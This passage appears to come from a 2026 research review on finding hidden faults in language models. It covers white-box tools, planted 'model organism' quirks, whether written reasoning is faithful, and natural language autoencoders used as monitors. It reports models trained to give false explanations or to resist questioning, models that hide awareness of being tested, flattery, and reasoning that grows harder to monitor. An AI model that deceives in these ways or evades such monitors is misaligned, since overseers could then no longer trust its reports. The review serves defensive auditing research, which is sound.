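A white-box tool may appear useful only because nobody asked the model the right question. In *Pando*, Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues (2026) designed an experiment to distinguish this from a real advantage. They trained 720 copies of a small model to make yes-or-no decisions, such as whether to break a safety policy, by a hidden rule that used one to four of ten facts about the situation. Some copies learned to explain their rule truthfully, some learned no explanation, and the rest learned to give a false one that cited irrelevant facts. An agent saw ten decisions and had to predict the others.

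Asking the model worked at least as well as any white-box method when the explanations were truthful. When they were absent or false, methods that measure how strongly each fact affects the output raised accuracy by three to five percentage points. Sparse autoencoders and several other tools gave no reliable benefit.

Zhong and colleagues also derived a limit on what such a tool can add. It can raise even an ideal investigator's accuracy by at most √(I/2), where I is the extra information the tool gives about the model's decision, beyond the observed decisions and any explanation. If I is 0.005 nats (a unit of information), the gain is at most √0.0025 = 0.05, or 5 percentage points. If the model's explanation is already a true and complete account of its rule, I is zero and the tool cannot improve the prediction.

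Retraining is another way to expose a fault when the investigator does not know what triggers it. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) found that finetuning a limited set of a model's parameters on a small fixed set of examples could reveal planted behaviours without a search for the right prompt. This could save a great deal of testing when the trigger is rare, but nobody has yet compared it properly with other methods.

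### Planted and natural faults

All these results depend on how the researchers planted the fault. In *The Model Organism Lottery*, Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026) used seven training methods to plant the same harmless quirks, such as a preference for Italian food or a habit of mentioning submarines in military discussions. They adjusted the training so that copies with the same quirk showed it about equally often, but the success of white-box tools still varied greatly between copies. Quirks were often harder to find when the researchers had mixed them into the model's original training data, which is closer to how a natural fault would arise. They were generally much harder to find in models that had learned them from another model's answers. The models had only about a billion parameters, so the differences may not be the same size in larger models.

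Planted faults can also be harder to find than natural ones. Sheshadri and colleagues trained their models to resist questioning, whereas an accidental fault may be easy to see. Their agent reliably found flattery through ordinary chat, just as users noticed it in GPT-4o.

Karvonen and colleagues tested white-box tools on natural failures. They showed an agent a conversation and a proposed edit to the prompt, and asked whether the edit would change the model's behaviour. Activation oracles, sparse autoencoders and the tool that translates activity into text had all helped investigators find planted faults, but none of them improved the agent's predictions. The tools' outputs usually mentioned both the relevant part of the prompt and the behaviour, but the translated text stated that the first caused the second for only 0.6% of the edits that had an effect.

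This is the most relevant evidence for ordinary debugging, though the task was narrow. The agent could only read the model's activity, while a real investigator would make the edit and look at the result. The causes tested were also in the prompt, which the agent could already see, so white-box tools might still help when the cause leaves no sign in the text.

### What a model's own reasoning reveals

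Investigators often look first at a model's written reasoning. If the reasoning attributes an answer to the user's suggestion, a tester can delete the suggestion and run the question again. The suggestion mattered if the answer changes, and was probably not needed to produce the answer if it stays the same.

Researchers disagree about how far to trust a model's written reasoning. Shah and Farquhar (2026) write in *A Summary of Recent Work (July 2026)* that their safety team at Google DeepMind helped move the field away from the belief that it is "often unfaithful". But when Karvonen and colleagues ran CHIVE on reasoning models, they found misleading reasoning in response to ordinary prompts, as well as many behaviours whose causes were hard to predict even with the reasoning visible. Both could be right. A model that needs many written steps to solve a problem has to include much of its work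 in the reasoning, while a quick choice of words or tone may not appear there. An explanation can also be fluent but baseless, as when a model describes an X-ray it was never given.

*How to train your model organism* (2026) measured how much behavioural investigations depend on a model's descriptions of itself. An agent tried to identify biases planted in models that performed clinical tasks. When the agent had only behavioural tools, its success correlated at 0.79 with how often a model's output mentioned the bias. An investigation that works well when a model's output includes its reasons may therefore work badly when the output never mentions the same bias.

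Training might make models better at explaining their behaviour. Karvonen and colleagues cite a method by Hase and Potts that gained 35 percentage points in tests where researchers had planted a hint in the question, but only 2 points on ordinary benchmark questions. Karvonen's team trained models on CHIVE's results to predict which edits would change the models' behaviour. The improvement extended to new kinds of prompt, but training models to explain their behaviour in their own words gave mixed results.

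Written reasoning may also become less informative as models improve. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and that OpenAI found GPT-6 Astra's reasoning harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. The AI Security Institute's *Technical primer* (2026) also warns that some of the most useful monitoring techniques could degrade.

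### White-box methods in December 2026

For years, Anthropic's interpretability team tried to explain fully how a model's internal parts produce its behaviour. This has proved difficult, and Lindsey says the team now concentrates on work likely to help with safety immediately or within about 18 months, including finding the root causes of unwanted behaviour. Google DeepMind's team announced a similar change a year earlier in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*. Tools that translate internal activity into text have turned out to be more practical, and Anthropic now runs monitors based on them in production. The team does not yet consider them reliable enough to be the main defence.

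The natural language autoencoder that Fraser-Taliente and colleagues built consists of two copies of a language model. One turns a snapshot of the target model's activity into a written description, and the other is trained to reconstruct the snapshot from the description alone. Training rewards the pair for accurate reconstruction, so the description has to contain information about the activity, but nothing in the training directly rewards the description for being true. In the pre-release audit of Claude Opus 4.6, researchers used the tool to find cases where Claude believed it was being tested but did not say so, and they checked these findings with other methods.

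*Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) objects that the copy that writes the description is a full language model and can add its own inferences. Nobody can tell which part of the activity produced which part of the text. A description such as "the model wants to please the user" could be a correct reading of the model's activity or a plausible guess from the conversation.

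An investigator can treat such a description as a hypothesis and test it with a behavioural experiment. Sparse autoencoders helped to expose the bias against AI regulation in AuditBench in this way. They showed features related to AI governance and criticism of government. These features did not prove that the model was biased, but they led the agent to keep asking about AI policy until the model's answers revealed that it was sceptical only of regulation that concerned AI.
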